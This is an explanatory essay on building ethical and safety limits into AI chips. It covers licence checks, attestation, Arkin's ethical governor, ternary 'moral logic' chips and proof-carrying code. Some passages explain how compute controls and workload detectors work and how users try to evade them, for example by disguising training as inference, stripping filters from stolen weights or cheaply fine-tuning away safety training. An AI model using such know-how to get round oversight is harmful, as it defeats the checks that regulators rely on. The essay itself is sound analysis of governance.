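# Building ethical and safety limits into AI chips: proposals, feasibility and the problem of agreeing what the limits are

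## What is a hardware governor for AI chips?

A hardware governor is a mechanism built into or around a computer chip that stops, limits or slows computation according to a rule. For AI, the chips are accelerators, the processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. Proposed rules range from "run only with a current licence" to "do not help anyone build a weapon". Much of the interest in governors comes from export control. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a chip that checks its own licence would keep enforcing such a restriction after the sale.

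Some of the necessary parts are already in chips on sale, but most of the designs have not been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty proposed mechanisms by readiness. It classes circuits that count a chip's operations, or switch the chip off from within, as still needing research and development.

### What an accelerator does

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables. To use the model, a computer turns the input, such as a question, into numbers and multiplies them by one table after another to produce a prediction, such as the next word of an answer. Engineers call this inference. Training runs the same multiplications over an enormous body of text, but the program also measures how wrong each prediction was and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying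 tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of these small calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few.

The unit of this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers, such as 0.5 × 3.2. Multiplying one two-by-two table of numbers by another takes eight multiplications and four additions, or 12 FLOP. The number of FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

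Training the most advanced AI models takes many thousands of chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the figure Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses as its yardstick. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to complete the Grok 4 run. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025). Finishing the Grok 4 run in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s at full rated speed, and more in practice, because real training never keeps every chip fully busy. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so the developer needs fast links between them.

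Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, according to an estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of computing as a tool of AI policy. Serving millions of people takes thousands, and inference as a whole uses more computing power than training does. But a person who wants one copy for one purpose needs very little hardware, which affects what a governor can prevent.

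Few firms can make these chips. An accelerator combines logic (the circuits that calculate), stacks of fast memory, and the packaging that joins them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic and does the packaging for the leading American designers, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, a technology that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it planned to build at least 60 in 2026, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine*. China is trying to build a rival supply chain, but James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that its lithography makers were producing about five machines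 a year, compared with ASML's 130, and that its extreme-ultraviolet prototype had not yet produced a chip.

Chip design is less concentrated than it was. Nvidia has about 70% of the AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), but Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all investing in their own chips. A law that required a governor in every new accelerator would have to bind a growing number of designers. For now, though, TSMC, which manufactures for the big cloud companies as well as Nvidia, would still make most of their chips.

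### Firmware, signatures and a key inside the chip

Most proposals for governors use a few tools from computer security. One is firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic behaviour, such as its clock speed. The maker can usually update firmware after selling the chip, so a rule written in it can change. The weakness is that an owner who dislikes the rule will want to install different firmware.

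Digital signatures are the usual defence. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. To sign the message 5, the maker raises 5 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 14. To check the signature, anyone can cube 14, divide by 33 and get back a remainder of 5. If someone changes the message to 6 along the way, the check still gives 5, which reveals the change. Finding the secret key means splitting 33 into 3 × 11, which is easy, but doing the same for a 600-digit number is beyond the practical reach of known methods.

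The maker signs a short numerical fingerprint of the whole firmware file. The chip stores the maker's public key, uses it to check the signature each time it starts, and loads the file only if the signature matches. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the iPhone, where mechanisms on the chip block the installation of unauthorised applications.

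A chip can also carry its own secret key. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys into the H100's silicon during manufacture. Such a key is protected so that the chip can sign with it but no program can read it, much as a bank card approves a payment without giving the shop its secret.

With a protected key, the chip can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about itself. To check whether a chip abroad is running approved firmware, an inspector sends it a new random number. The chip combines that number with the fingerprint of its current firmware, signs the result and returns it, and the inspector checks the signature against the maker's records. Because the number is different each time, the owner cannot reuse an answer from when the chip was running approved firmware. Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data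 centres, and many online games use a similar method to catch cheats. A government trying to remove the restrictions on a warehouse of accelerators would have ample funds and physical access to the chips, and CNAS cautions that commercial versions of these tools do not usually have to withstand such an attacker.

### What would the governor measure?

The word "governor" comes from older machinery. In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with two heavy balls on a spindle that turned with the engine's shaft. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outward and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed, the balls sank and the valve opened again. The device measured only speed and responded in the same fixed way whatever the engine was used for.

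The response of a governor on an AI chip is easy to specify, since it can keep the chip from starting, halt it or slow it down, but deciding what the governor should measure is much harder. Ansari notes that the H100 already has internal counters for operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power draw. A designer could attach a limit to any of these, but none of them measures harm. For example, a model may use about as many operations to answer a question about making a vaccine as to answer one about making a pathogen. Proposals therefore differ in the kind of rule the hardware would apply, and some kinds of rule take more judgement to check than others.

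A permission rule concerns who may use a chip, or whether its use is currently authorised. For example, an accelerator might run only while it holds an unexpired licence signed by a regulator. The chip has to verify a signature and compare two dates, while any judgement is made earlier, when the regulator decides whether to grant the licence. Intel already sells something similar. *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (Shah, 2024) describes a subscription service that lets customers turn features of Intel's server chips on and off.

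A quantity rule limits something the chip can count, such as "Halt this training run after 10^26 operations." The law already contains similar numbers, such as the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the developer of a general-purpose model has extra duties. This kind of rule is the closest to Watt's device. The counting is simple in principle, but someone or something has to decide whether a workload is AI training or a climate simulation, and whether two jobs on two sites are really one run. Ansari reports that statistical classifiers have distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. A quantity rule may therefore need a modest amount of pattern recognition as well as counting. One design would give this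 job to a guarantee processor, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes as a small supervisory processor sealed in the same tamper-proof box as the accelerator, where it can monitor every instruction and data transfer.

A content rule, such as "do not help to build a weapon", concerns what a computation means or will cause, so the checker must interpret it. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask about the lethal dose of a drug, and the multiplications inside the chip look alike in both cases. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", which would test a military robot's actions against the laws of war before it fired, would enforce rules of this kind. Attestation does not help much, because it can establish that a certain model used a certain amount of computing, but not whether the result was harmful. *Resourced Authority* (2026) states this limit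 explicitly, so its design leaves questions of harm to a verifier outside the chip.

The rules that hardware can check most easily are the least closely related to the harms people want to prevent. A chip with a valid licence will still run for someone planning a poisoning. A cap on the number of operations stops a large medical project but not a small malicious one. A rule about content would address the harm directly, but only if the checker can recognise it.

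### Why put the limit in hardware?

Developers already apply content rules in software. They train models to decline certain requests, and they run separate programs, called filters, that inspect a model's inputs or outputs and block what looks harmful. But because a model is a file, someone who steals or downloads the weights can easily copy them and run the copy without the filters. Further training that takes little computation compared with the original run can also undo some of the model's safety training. Governments don't have a good record of containing algorithms either. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, the signature scheme in the toy example above.

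*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes four properties that make AI chips easier to regulate. Chips are excludable, meaning that capacity one company is using is unavailable to anyone else, and whoever holds a chip can lock others out. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and read their specifications. Large collections of them are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters are usually visible in satellite images. Because so few firms make the chips, a government could have each one registered at the factory and track it from there.

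This is a good argument for limiting the training of very large models and services with millions of users, but a much weaker one for stopping an individual who already has a capable model and a few dozen chips. It would also weaken if developers learned to train across many scattered sites, which would make large projects harder to detect, or if China built its own lithography machines in quantity, which would make chips harder to withhold. Even today, an inspector who finds a data centre still doesn't know what is running inside it, which is the reason for wanting a mechanism on the chip as well as customs officers and satellites.

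### How the idea reached policy

The CNAS report, published in January 2024, combined these pieces into a proposal to the US government. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a hardened security module that blocked it from working unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. CNAS argued that much of the technology was already in commercial chips and that leading firms could close the gaps in 18 months to four years. It asked the White House for an executive order to set up a working group, and suggested rewarding chip companies that did the work with better access to export markets. Congress took up a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which aims to detect whether exported chips have been smuggled. The March 2026 text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026),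 defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic visits by auditors, so an exporter might comply without a governor. The Semiconductor Industry Association still called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026 Congress was still considering whether to fold the bill into the annual defence act.

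## How would a chip apply moral rules?

The most detailed design for a machine that applies moral rules is the ethical governor, which was designed for armed robots. Ronald Arkin developed it at the Georgia Institute of Technology with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, and they described it in 2009. The governor is software that sits between the program that chooses a drone's actions and the machinery that performs them, and it blocks any attack that breaks its rules. The proposals for AI chips are much vaguer, so Arkin's design is the best guide to the steps an "ethical chip" would have to carry out.

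### Arkin's governor, step by step

When the drone's control program proposes an attack, the governor gathers data from the sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence, and turns them into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". To identify the target, the vision system gives each object a label, such as "combatant", and a number for how certain the label is. If that number passes a threshold chosen before the mission, the governor records "target discriminated" as true, meaning that the drone has told a legitimate target from a civilian. If the threshold were 0.9 and the certainty 0.88, for example, the drone could not fire, though it might manoeuvre for a better look.

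The governor then applies its rules. Each rule is a short record containing a logical formula, a plain description, the law or order it comes from, and a switch that makes it active or inactive. Rules from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, and changing them requires two keys. Rules of engagement, which are the orders for a particular mission, go into a short-term store. The governor checks prohibitions first, and any one that applies stops the attack. If none applies, it checks for an obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and the drone fires only if it finds one.

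An attack that gets this far still has to be proportionate. The program starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release position that would cause the least estimated death and damage without breaking a prohibition. It compares that estimate with the military importance of the target, which a person rates from 1 to 5. At level 2 the prototype accepts low collateral damage but not medium, and at level 5 it accepts even high damage. If the estimated damage is too great, the program tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable it blocks the attack and reports the reason.

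In symbols, the governor permits an attack only if

D AND NOT (F1 OR F2 OR …) AND (O1 OR O2 OR …) AND P

where D means "target discriminated", each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an obligation that applies, and P means that the damage is proportionate.

In one test case, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it may attack, and its control program proposes to fire. The relevant prohibition protects cultural property, and its formula is "target discriminated AND target near a cultural landmark". The drone has identified the soldiers and a cemetery counts as a landmark, so both parts are true and the governor blocks the attack. If the same soldiers were on an empty road, the second part would be false and the governor would then look for an obligation.

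### The difficulty is in the inputs

A single AND gate could handle the logic in this example. That takes about six transistors, and a modern accelerator has tens of billions. Finding out whether the two statements are true is the hard part. Something has to tell an enemy soldier from a mourner, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender. Somebody has to mark the cemetery on a map and decide how near counts as "near". If the map leaves the cemetery out, the prohibition won't protect the funeral, even if the logic works correctly.

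Human crews have made fatal mistakes of this kind. In July 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, a civilian airliner, over the Persian Gulf. *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (Fleischman, 2015) traces the error partly to a radar tag. The patrol's computers had recently assigned the tag to a friendly fighter that was coming in to land, then reassigned it to the airliner, which let the crew read the data as an attack. Even a perfect rule against shooting down airliners would not have prevented a governor that received the same data from making this mistake.

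Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research, and said they believed it would ultimately be possible despite the fog of war. Their prototype could not test this because it ran in a simulator, where no real camera had to recognise a soldier or a cemetery. The designers set the drone's control program to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In another test, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, and permitted the strike although it might kill the people in the taxi. The tests showed that the software applies its rules as written, but the weapon data and damage limits were hypothetical. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the team had never intended to field the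 system and that the project ended around 2010.

Arkin's defence is that a robot has to apply moral principles but doesn't have to work them out, since people have already written them into the laws of war. This division of labour is reasonable, but applying a principle can take as much judgement as writing it. Fleischman cites Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who argue that a governor would need a complete description of every relevant aspect of the situation, which amounts to "a God's eye view". That requirement seems too strong for some rules. For example, a drone can avoid bombing a hospital whose coordinates are known if it has a good map and a good estimate of the blast. The requirement seems about right for rules on who counts as a civilian. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's survey of the debate, *Robots and respect*, treats machine perception and the role of context as separate challenges. Better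 cameras may help a robot to notice that a man is carrying a rifle, but not to work out whether he is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep.

Arkin told Weng that it is impossible to capture all of human morality or all the laws of war, and that such a system should work only in very narrow situations, like clearing a building or countering a sniper. By contrast, the owner of an AI chip can use it for almost anything.

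Arkin later adapted the governor for a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease and their carers get along, using occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war. The robot is supposed to step in if, for example, they start yelling at each other. Shouting is fairly easy to detect, but Arkin said that "the hard part is recognizing when dignity is being abridged".

### Newer governors have the same gap

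Engineers have kept improving Arkin's governor. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), which proposes a governor that tracks behaviour over time, lists several successors. Alan Winfield and colleagues designed a "consequence engine", which simulates the likely result of each action before allowing it, and Louise Dennis and colleagues used mathematical methods to verify governors' decisions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) turns ethical requirements into formal rules that a separate program enforces while a robot is working. For robot arms, *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a check against written rules.

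*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a program, written in C, that chooses between possible actions using a ranked list of values. Protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respect for autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. To compare two actions, the program counts how many rules each would break at each level, starting from the top, and prefers the action that breaks fewer rules at the first level where the counts differ.

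Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth would endanger a life, so it breaks one rule at level 100. Lying breaks one rule at level 50 but none at level 100, so the program chooses the lie. The designers don't have to write an exception that allows lying to save a life, because it follows from the ranking. They can also make a rule strict, in which case the program rejects any action that breaks it as long as an alternative breaks no strict rule. If two actions break the same number of rules at every level, the program reports that its rules don't rank one above the other.

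All this is simple enough to build as a circuit. But the program starts from a form with fields such as "endanger human life" and "deliberate lie", each marked true or false, and something else has to fill in the form. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their program can run without definitions of "truth" or "privacy", and that a formally correct decision may still be wrong in practice if the form is wrong. Someone must also decide how likely harm must be before "endanger human life" is marked true, since a true-or-false field cannot hold a probability. The logic is more flexible than Arkin's, but it still depends on something else to translate the situation into the form correctly.

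### Would the owner want a governor?

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that comparing a robot's ethical governor to Watt's steam-engine governor is dangerously misleading. A mill owner wanted the engine to run at a steady speed and had no reason to defeat the device, but a robot's designer or operator may want to do what the ethical governor forbids. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias says that impartial moral rules would sometimes favour the enemy, which no army could accept, so an army will install a version of morality that favours its own side. He adds that the enemy cannot check this because the program is secret. Matthias would have independent outsiders build the moral component and make its code public.

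Matthias also objects that rules of engagement contradict each other. In the rules Arkin quotes from the Kosovo conflict, one clause protects civilians and civilian objects, but another, as Matthias reads it, makes any aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target, including an airliner. This objection is weaker because Arkin's governor checks prohibitions first, so a ban on attacking civilians would take priority, provided the governor had correctly identified the aircraft.

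Arkin, though not replying directly to Matthias, argues in *Ethical Robots* (Communications of the ACM) that armies have their own reasons to want restraint. Breaking the laws of war can lead to war crimes charges, hurt soldiers' morale and make the local population more hostile, which is why armies already train human soldiers to obey those laws.

These are good reasons for an army to want a governor in general, but they may not persuade a commander who wants to take a particular shot. In Arkin's design, if the robot refuses to fire, the system explains why, and two people can then overrule it. A report goes to military lawyers afterwards. Arkin hopes the report would discourage illegal attacks, and it might. But a governor with this override mainly warns and keeps a record rather than preventing an attack, so it works best for an owner who mostly wants to follow the rules.

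The conflict of interest that Matthias describes is sharper for AI chips. Many proposed hardware governors are meant to restrain an owner who does not want them, such as a company using smuggled accelerators, and letting that owner override them would defeat the purpose. The main appeal of putting moral rules into the silicon is that the owner cannot easily edit them there.

### Proposals for ethics in silicon

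The most elaborate of these proposals is a project called Ternary Moral Logic. Ordinary digital circuits use two voltage levels, for 0 and 1, and the project would use three. In *Hardware-Enforceable Ethical Governance*, 1.1 volts means "proceed", 0 volts means "refuse" and 0.55 volts means "pause". One part of the chip does the AI's work while another checks it, and no result leaves the chip until the second part clears it. During a pause, the circuit itself stops passing data, so software could not skip the pause. The chip would also have to log each decision before acting on it.

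Circuits with three voltage levels are a real field of engineering, and one could probably make a chip pause. But the design gives no method for deciding which of the three voltages to assign to an action. *Ternary Moral Logic Constitutional Survivability* includes a few lines of outline code in which the system refuses if a number called "confidence" is below a lower threshold, proceeds if it is above an upper threshold, and pauses if it is in between. The code doesn't show where the number comes from, although the whole moral judgement depends on it. According to *Ternary Moral Logic Integration with Advanced AI Systems*, the chip would pause for 500 milliseconds when it "detects high-stakes intent". The project mentions an engineering report on machine learning for classifying intent, which suggests that a trained model would make the judgement and the special circuit would only carry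 it out.

Nobody has built the chip. *Ternary Moral Logic Constitutional Survivability* rates the hardware version as "speculative", reports no working installations, and estimates that development would take five to seven years and cost $2 billion to $5 billion. The performance figures in *Hardware-Enforceable Ethical Governance*, such as 55% lower power use than a comparable design, come from a circuit that adds four-bit numbers. The same document acknowledges that the hardware can enforce a rule but cannot guarantee that the rule captures what people intended.

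Other proposals are less specific. In *The Hardware Imperative for AI Alignment*, Eckes proposes fixing the paths that data can take through a chip, so that harmful routing becomes "physically impossible to compute". The abstract doesn't explain how to tell which routing is harmful, and it reports no device. In *Good Idea?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, scottanthonyruffolo suggests an "ethical chip" containing a chain of "ethical gems" made of code. The system would shut down if anything interrupted the chain. The post doesn't specify what any gem would contain, and leaves the hardware and the language for writing gems as next steps. The first person to reply objected that ethics differ between societies.

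All three proposals are mainly about making a chip's verdict hard to bypass, and contain very little about how the chip would reach it. Arkin's governor at least had a list of the facts it needed, and its designers knew they were assuming a robot could supply those facts.

### What can an accelerator observe?

A governor on board a drone can at least use the drone's sensors to try to recognise a hospital. An accelerator's circuits handle numbers, instructions and traffic to and from memory, none of which is labelled as representing a person, an injury or consent.

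In a toy model, the word "heal" might be the pair of numbers 2 and 7, and "harm" the pair 7 and 2. The chip multiplies each pair by the same two-by-two table of weights, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The results are 23 and 32 for "heal", and 13 and 22 for "harm". Each word takes four multiplications and two additions, so a counter on the chip would record 6 FLOP in both cases. The results differ, but nothing about 13 and 22 marks them as morally worse than 23 and 32. In another model, "harm" would have different numbers.

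The same is true of full-size models. A standard language model does roughly two operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, or 42 trillion for a 300-token answer. That answer could be a bank's letter warning customers about fraud or a fraudster's letter pretending to come from the bank. If the requests and answers are the same length in both cases, the chip runs essentially the same instructions and moves the same amount of data. Some models use different groups of weights for different words, so the chip's activity would differ slightly between the two letters, but the difference would not show which one was the fraud.

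Outside observers can use a chip's physical behaviour to identify the kind of computing it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200, a recent accelerator, while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy. Training was especially easy to recognise because it includes a step that adjusts the model's weights. They also ran the kind of test that Ansari found missing, in which they tried four ways of making training look like inference. Their strengthened detector still caught at least 99% of the training in three of them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also tests disguised training runs, using readings from the chip's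 own monitoring instruments. These results are encouraging for rules about the kind or amount of computing. They don't help with moral rules, because a model trained to design medicines and one trained to design poisons both go through the same adjustment step.

The chip does hold the meaning of the fraudster's letter, encoded as a series of numbers. A guarantee processor that could read every data transfer might turn those numbers back into text. It would then need something that could understand the text, most likely another AI model, which raises the question of how capable a checker has to be.

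Even a system that understood text perfectly would sometimes miss a harmful request, because the wording may be identical to that of a harmless one, as when a nurse and a poisoner ask the same question. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers what rules a guarantee processor could enforce, concludes that detecting and preventing malicious use directly is unlikely to be feasible. Whether a use is malicious usually depends on what someone does with the result of a computation, and neither the chip nor the model running on it has reliable access to that information.

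It suggests an indirect alternative, in which a chip could run only particular models with particular protections against misuse switched on. The hardware would have to recognise an approved program, which signatures and attestation already make possible. The moral judgement would stay in the software and with whoever approved it.

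## Could a chip demand proof that a program is safe?

If a program came with a mathematical proof that it is safe, a chip could check the proof before running the program. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested this to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he argues that research on safe AI does not stop people from deliberately running unsafe systems, and that policing the spread of software is "essentially impossible". He proposes having the hardware check each program instead, because very few factories can make advanced chips.

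Russell distinguishes two types of machine. Type A, which includes most computers today, runs any program unless it is known to be malicious. Virus scanners on these machines look for known threats, so a new virus can get through. Type B runs a program only if it has been shown to be safe, so a new virus would be blocked by default. Russell says the evidence of safety could at first be a signature from an authorised software producer, which many web browsers already check. Later, each program would carry its own proof of safety. He admits that the switch would be a huge job for governments, industry and users, but thinks software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that run only on type B machines.

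A signature shows who approved a program, while a proof shows something about what the program does, regardless of who wrote it. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, which Russell cites for the technique, calls the signature approach weak because it depends on personal authority. Even a trusted programmer can make a mistake or act maliciously, and the signature on the faulty program is still valid.

### A program that carries its own proof

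Necula and Lee invented proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) to protect the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system. Outside programs run faster inside the kernel, but one that writes to the wrong place in memory can corrupt the whole machine. The usual defence was to check each memory access as the program ran, which slowed it down. Necula and Lee did all the checking before the program started.

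In their example, the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user. An entry holds two numbers, a tag and a data value, stored 8 bytes apart. A user's program may read both numbers in its own entry, and may change the data value only if the tag is not zero. It may not touch the rest of the table. If the tag is at address 1000, the data value is at 1008 and the next user's entry starts at 1016. This program adds 1 to the data value when the rules allow it:

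1. Add 8 to the tag's address to get the data address.
2. Read the data value.
3. Subtract 8 from the data address and read the tag there.
4. Add 1 to the copy of the data value.
5. If the tag is zero, skip to line 7.
6. Write the new value to the data address.
7. Stop.

The kernel works through these lines and collects every condition that must hold for the memory accesses to be legal. If *a* is the tag's address, the result is

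read(*a* + 8) AND read(*a* + 8 − 8) AND (if tag ≠ 0, then write(*a* + 8))

where read(*x*) means that the program may read address *x*, and write(*x*) that it may write there. The kernel's published rules supply three premises: read(*a*), read(*a* + 8), and "if tag ≠ 0, then write(*a* + 8)".

The proof takes a few lines. The first condition is already a premise. The second follows because *a* + 8 − 8 equals *a*, and read(*a*) is a premise. The same arithmetic shows that the tag the program tests in line 5 is the tag in the user's own entry, so the third condition follows from the third premise. The proof doesn't assume that *a* is 1000, so it holds wherever the entry is.

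A cheat cannot use this proof to get an unsafe program accepted, because the kernel works out the conditions from the code it receives. If someone deletes line 5, the last condition requires write(*a* + 8) to hold whatever the tag is, which the premises don't support. If someone changes line 6 to write to address 1016, the proof would have to establish write(*a* + 16), which no premise allows. A change that leaves the proof valid is harmless, since the altered program still obeys the rules.

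A proof about a loop also needs a statement that holds on every pass, which the program's author supplies. Suppose a program uses a loop to clear its own block of 100 memory cells, numbered 0 to 99. The statement could be "the cell number is between 0 and 99 whenever the program writes". The proof shows that the statement is true on the first pass, and that if it is true on one pass, it is true on the next. This covers every pass without anyone running the program.

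Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of code and took 1.4 milliseconds to approve the table program on a 1996 workstation. They also tested four packet filters, which are small programs that pick out the network traffic an application needs. These were about ten times faster than filters built in the standard way because they needed no checks while running.

### Finding a proof and checking one

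When the software needed no human help, it found proofs for the packet filters in 5 to 10 seconds. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The longest filter had only 47 instructions. For bigger programs, finding a proof can take vastly longer than checking it, because only finding it requires a search.

Suppose that a proof is 20 steps long and each step offers ten possible moves. A computer that tried a billion sequences of moves per second would need about 3,000 years to try all 10^20. To check a finished proof, it only has to confirm that each of the 20 steps follows from what came before. Good search software avoids most dead ends. For example, if it can guess a useful halfway result, it has two ten-step searches to do, which total 20 billion sequences and would take 20 seconds.

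The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro built a much larger proposal on this difference in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They point out that a complete checker for Metamath, a system that can express mainstream mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The proof can come from a friendly AI or a hostile one, since neither can produce a valid proof of a false theorem. Their scheme allows AI to write the program and the proof but not the checker.

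Proof checking is attractive for a hardware governor because the chip, or a guarantee processor beside it, would need only a simple checker. The developer would have to find the proof. A very long proof would still take time and memory to check, but the check would not depend on what the program was for.

### From safe programs to safe machines

Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the idea to much more than memory. They call a chip "provably compliant hardware" if it can run only code that comes with a proof that it meets the chip's specification. More generally, a "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks an action against a formal rule before allowing it. The action might be running a program, flying a drone or making a strand of DNA.

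In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Provable contracts would give several chances to stop them. The data centre's chips would not run uncertified AI programs, and the DNA machine and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the contracts first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to AI chips and the factories that make them. They compare the system to drug regulation, where a company has to satisfy the authorities before it can sell a medicine, except that the hardware would enforce the rules.

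Rules need updating, so the proposal also includes "provable meta-contracts", contracts that control how other contracts change. A meta-contract might require a certain vote before anyone could alter a chip's specification, or require every contract to respect local law. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a meta-contract at the highest level might contain basic human values.

In Necula and Lee's design, the kernel protects itself, so whoever runs the machine has every reason to write good rules and leave them on. An AI chip that enforces provable contracts, however, protects other people from its owner, so someone else has to write the rules and prevent the owner from changing them. Russell likes proofs partly because they would avoid "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". I think proofs would remove only part of that burden, because somebody would still have to approve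 the specification even if nobody had to approve each program.

### Could today's AI pass the check?

A chip mostly could not demand proof that a program is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro say the powerful programs in their scheme will generally not be neural networks, a claim they call controversial. Every current language model is built on neural networks, and its inner workings look "far too messy" to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to discover knowledge and methods, then convert these into ordinary software that can be proved safe.

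They see two ways to do the conversion. A language model could write the program itself, much as a physicist can write down the laws of motion without knowing how her brain works. Or a second AI could examine the first one's network and extract the methods it had learned, using tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do. They don't expect the resulting software to be slower or weaker, because they think the special strength of neural networks is learning, and that conventional code can do the same job once the learning is over.

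That may be true of a method for sorting numbers or steering a rocket, but it is much less obvious for the ability to hold a conversation or recognise a face, which may have no compact description to extract. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn most of its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. Two years later, in *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) still described it as a conjecture that the share of knowledge an AI can export grows with its intelligence.

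Training is another difficulty. Discovering the knowledge requires running an unverified neural network on the same powerful chips that are supposed to block unverified programs. One possible solution is to prove something about the container instead of the network, such as that the training program can send data only to an approved store. Such a proof would help, but it wouldn't protect the people who later examined the network or used its output.

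The container also shows that a proof can be correct but nearly irrelevant. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and the model's weights are data that it reads. A developer could prove that this program never writes outside its own memory, whatever the weights are. A type-B chip that demanded only memory safety would therefore run a model trained to help poisoners.

### What AI can now prove

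In 2023 the main obstacle seemed to be the work of writing proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro divided the creation of proof-carrying code into four jobs: discovering the method, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. They considered the last two the really hard ones. People had done both for a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, but only with "gargantuan effort".

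AI has made these jobs much easier. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the Metamath theorems it attempted, and in 2022 a Meta system reached 82.6%. For software, Tegmark reported in November 2025 that AI could prove that existing code met its specification in 96% of test cases, up from 68% a year earlier. He also tested a harder task he calls vericoding, in which a person writes only the specification and the AI writes the code and the proof. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in the general-purpose language Rust, and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use for proofs. His group was using such tools to verify the messaging app Signal.

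Even a 27% success rate is useful, because the checker rejects the failed attempts. Those failures waste computing time but don't get a faulty program approved. The figures are also a year old, and AI has improved considerably since then. It seems reasonable to expect that, for ordinary software with a clear specification, finding the proof will soon take little effort.

This progress helps much less with writing the specification. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could easily prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The checker can't detect the omission, because it compares the code only with the specification, not with what the person wanted.

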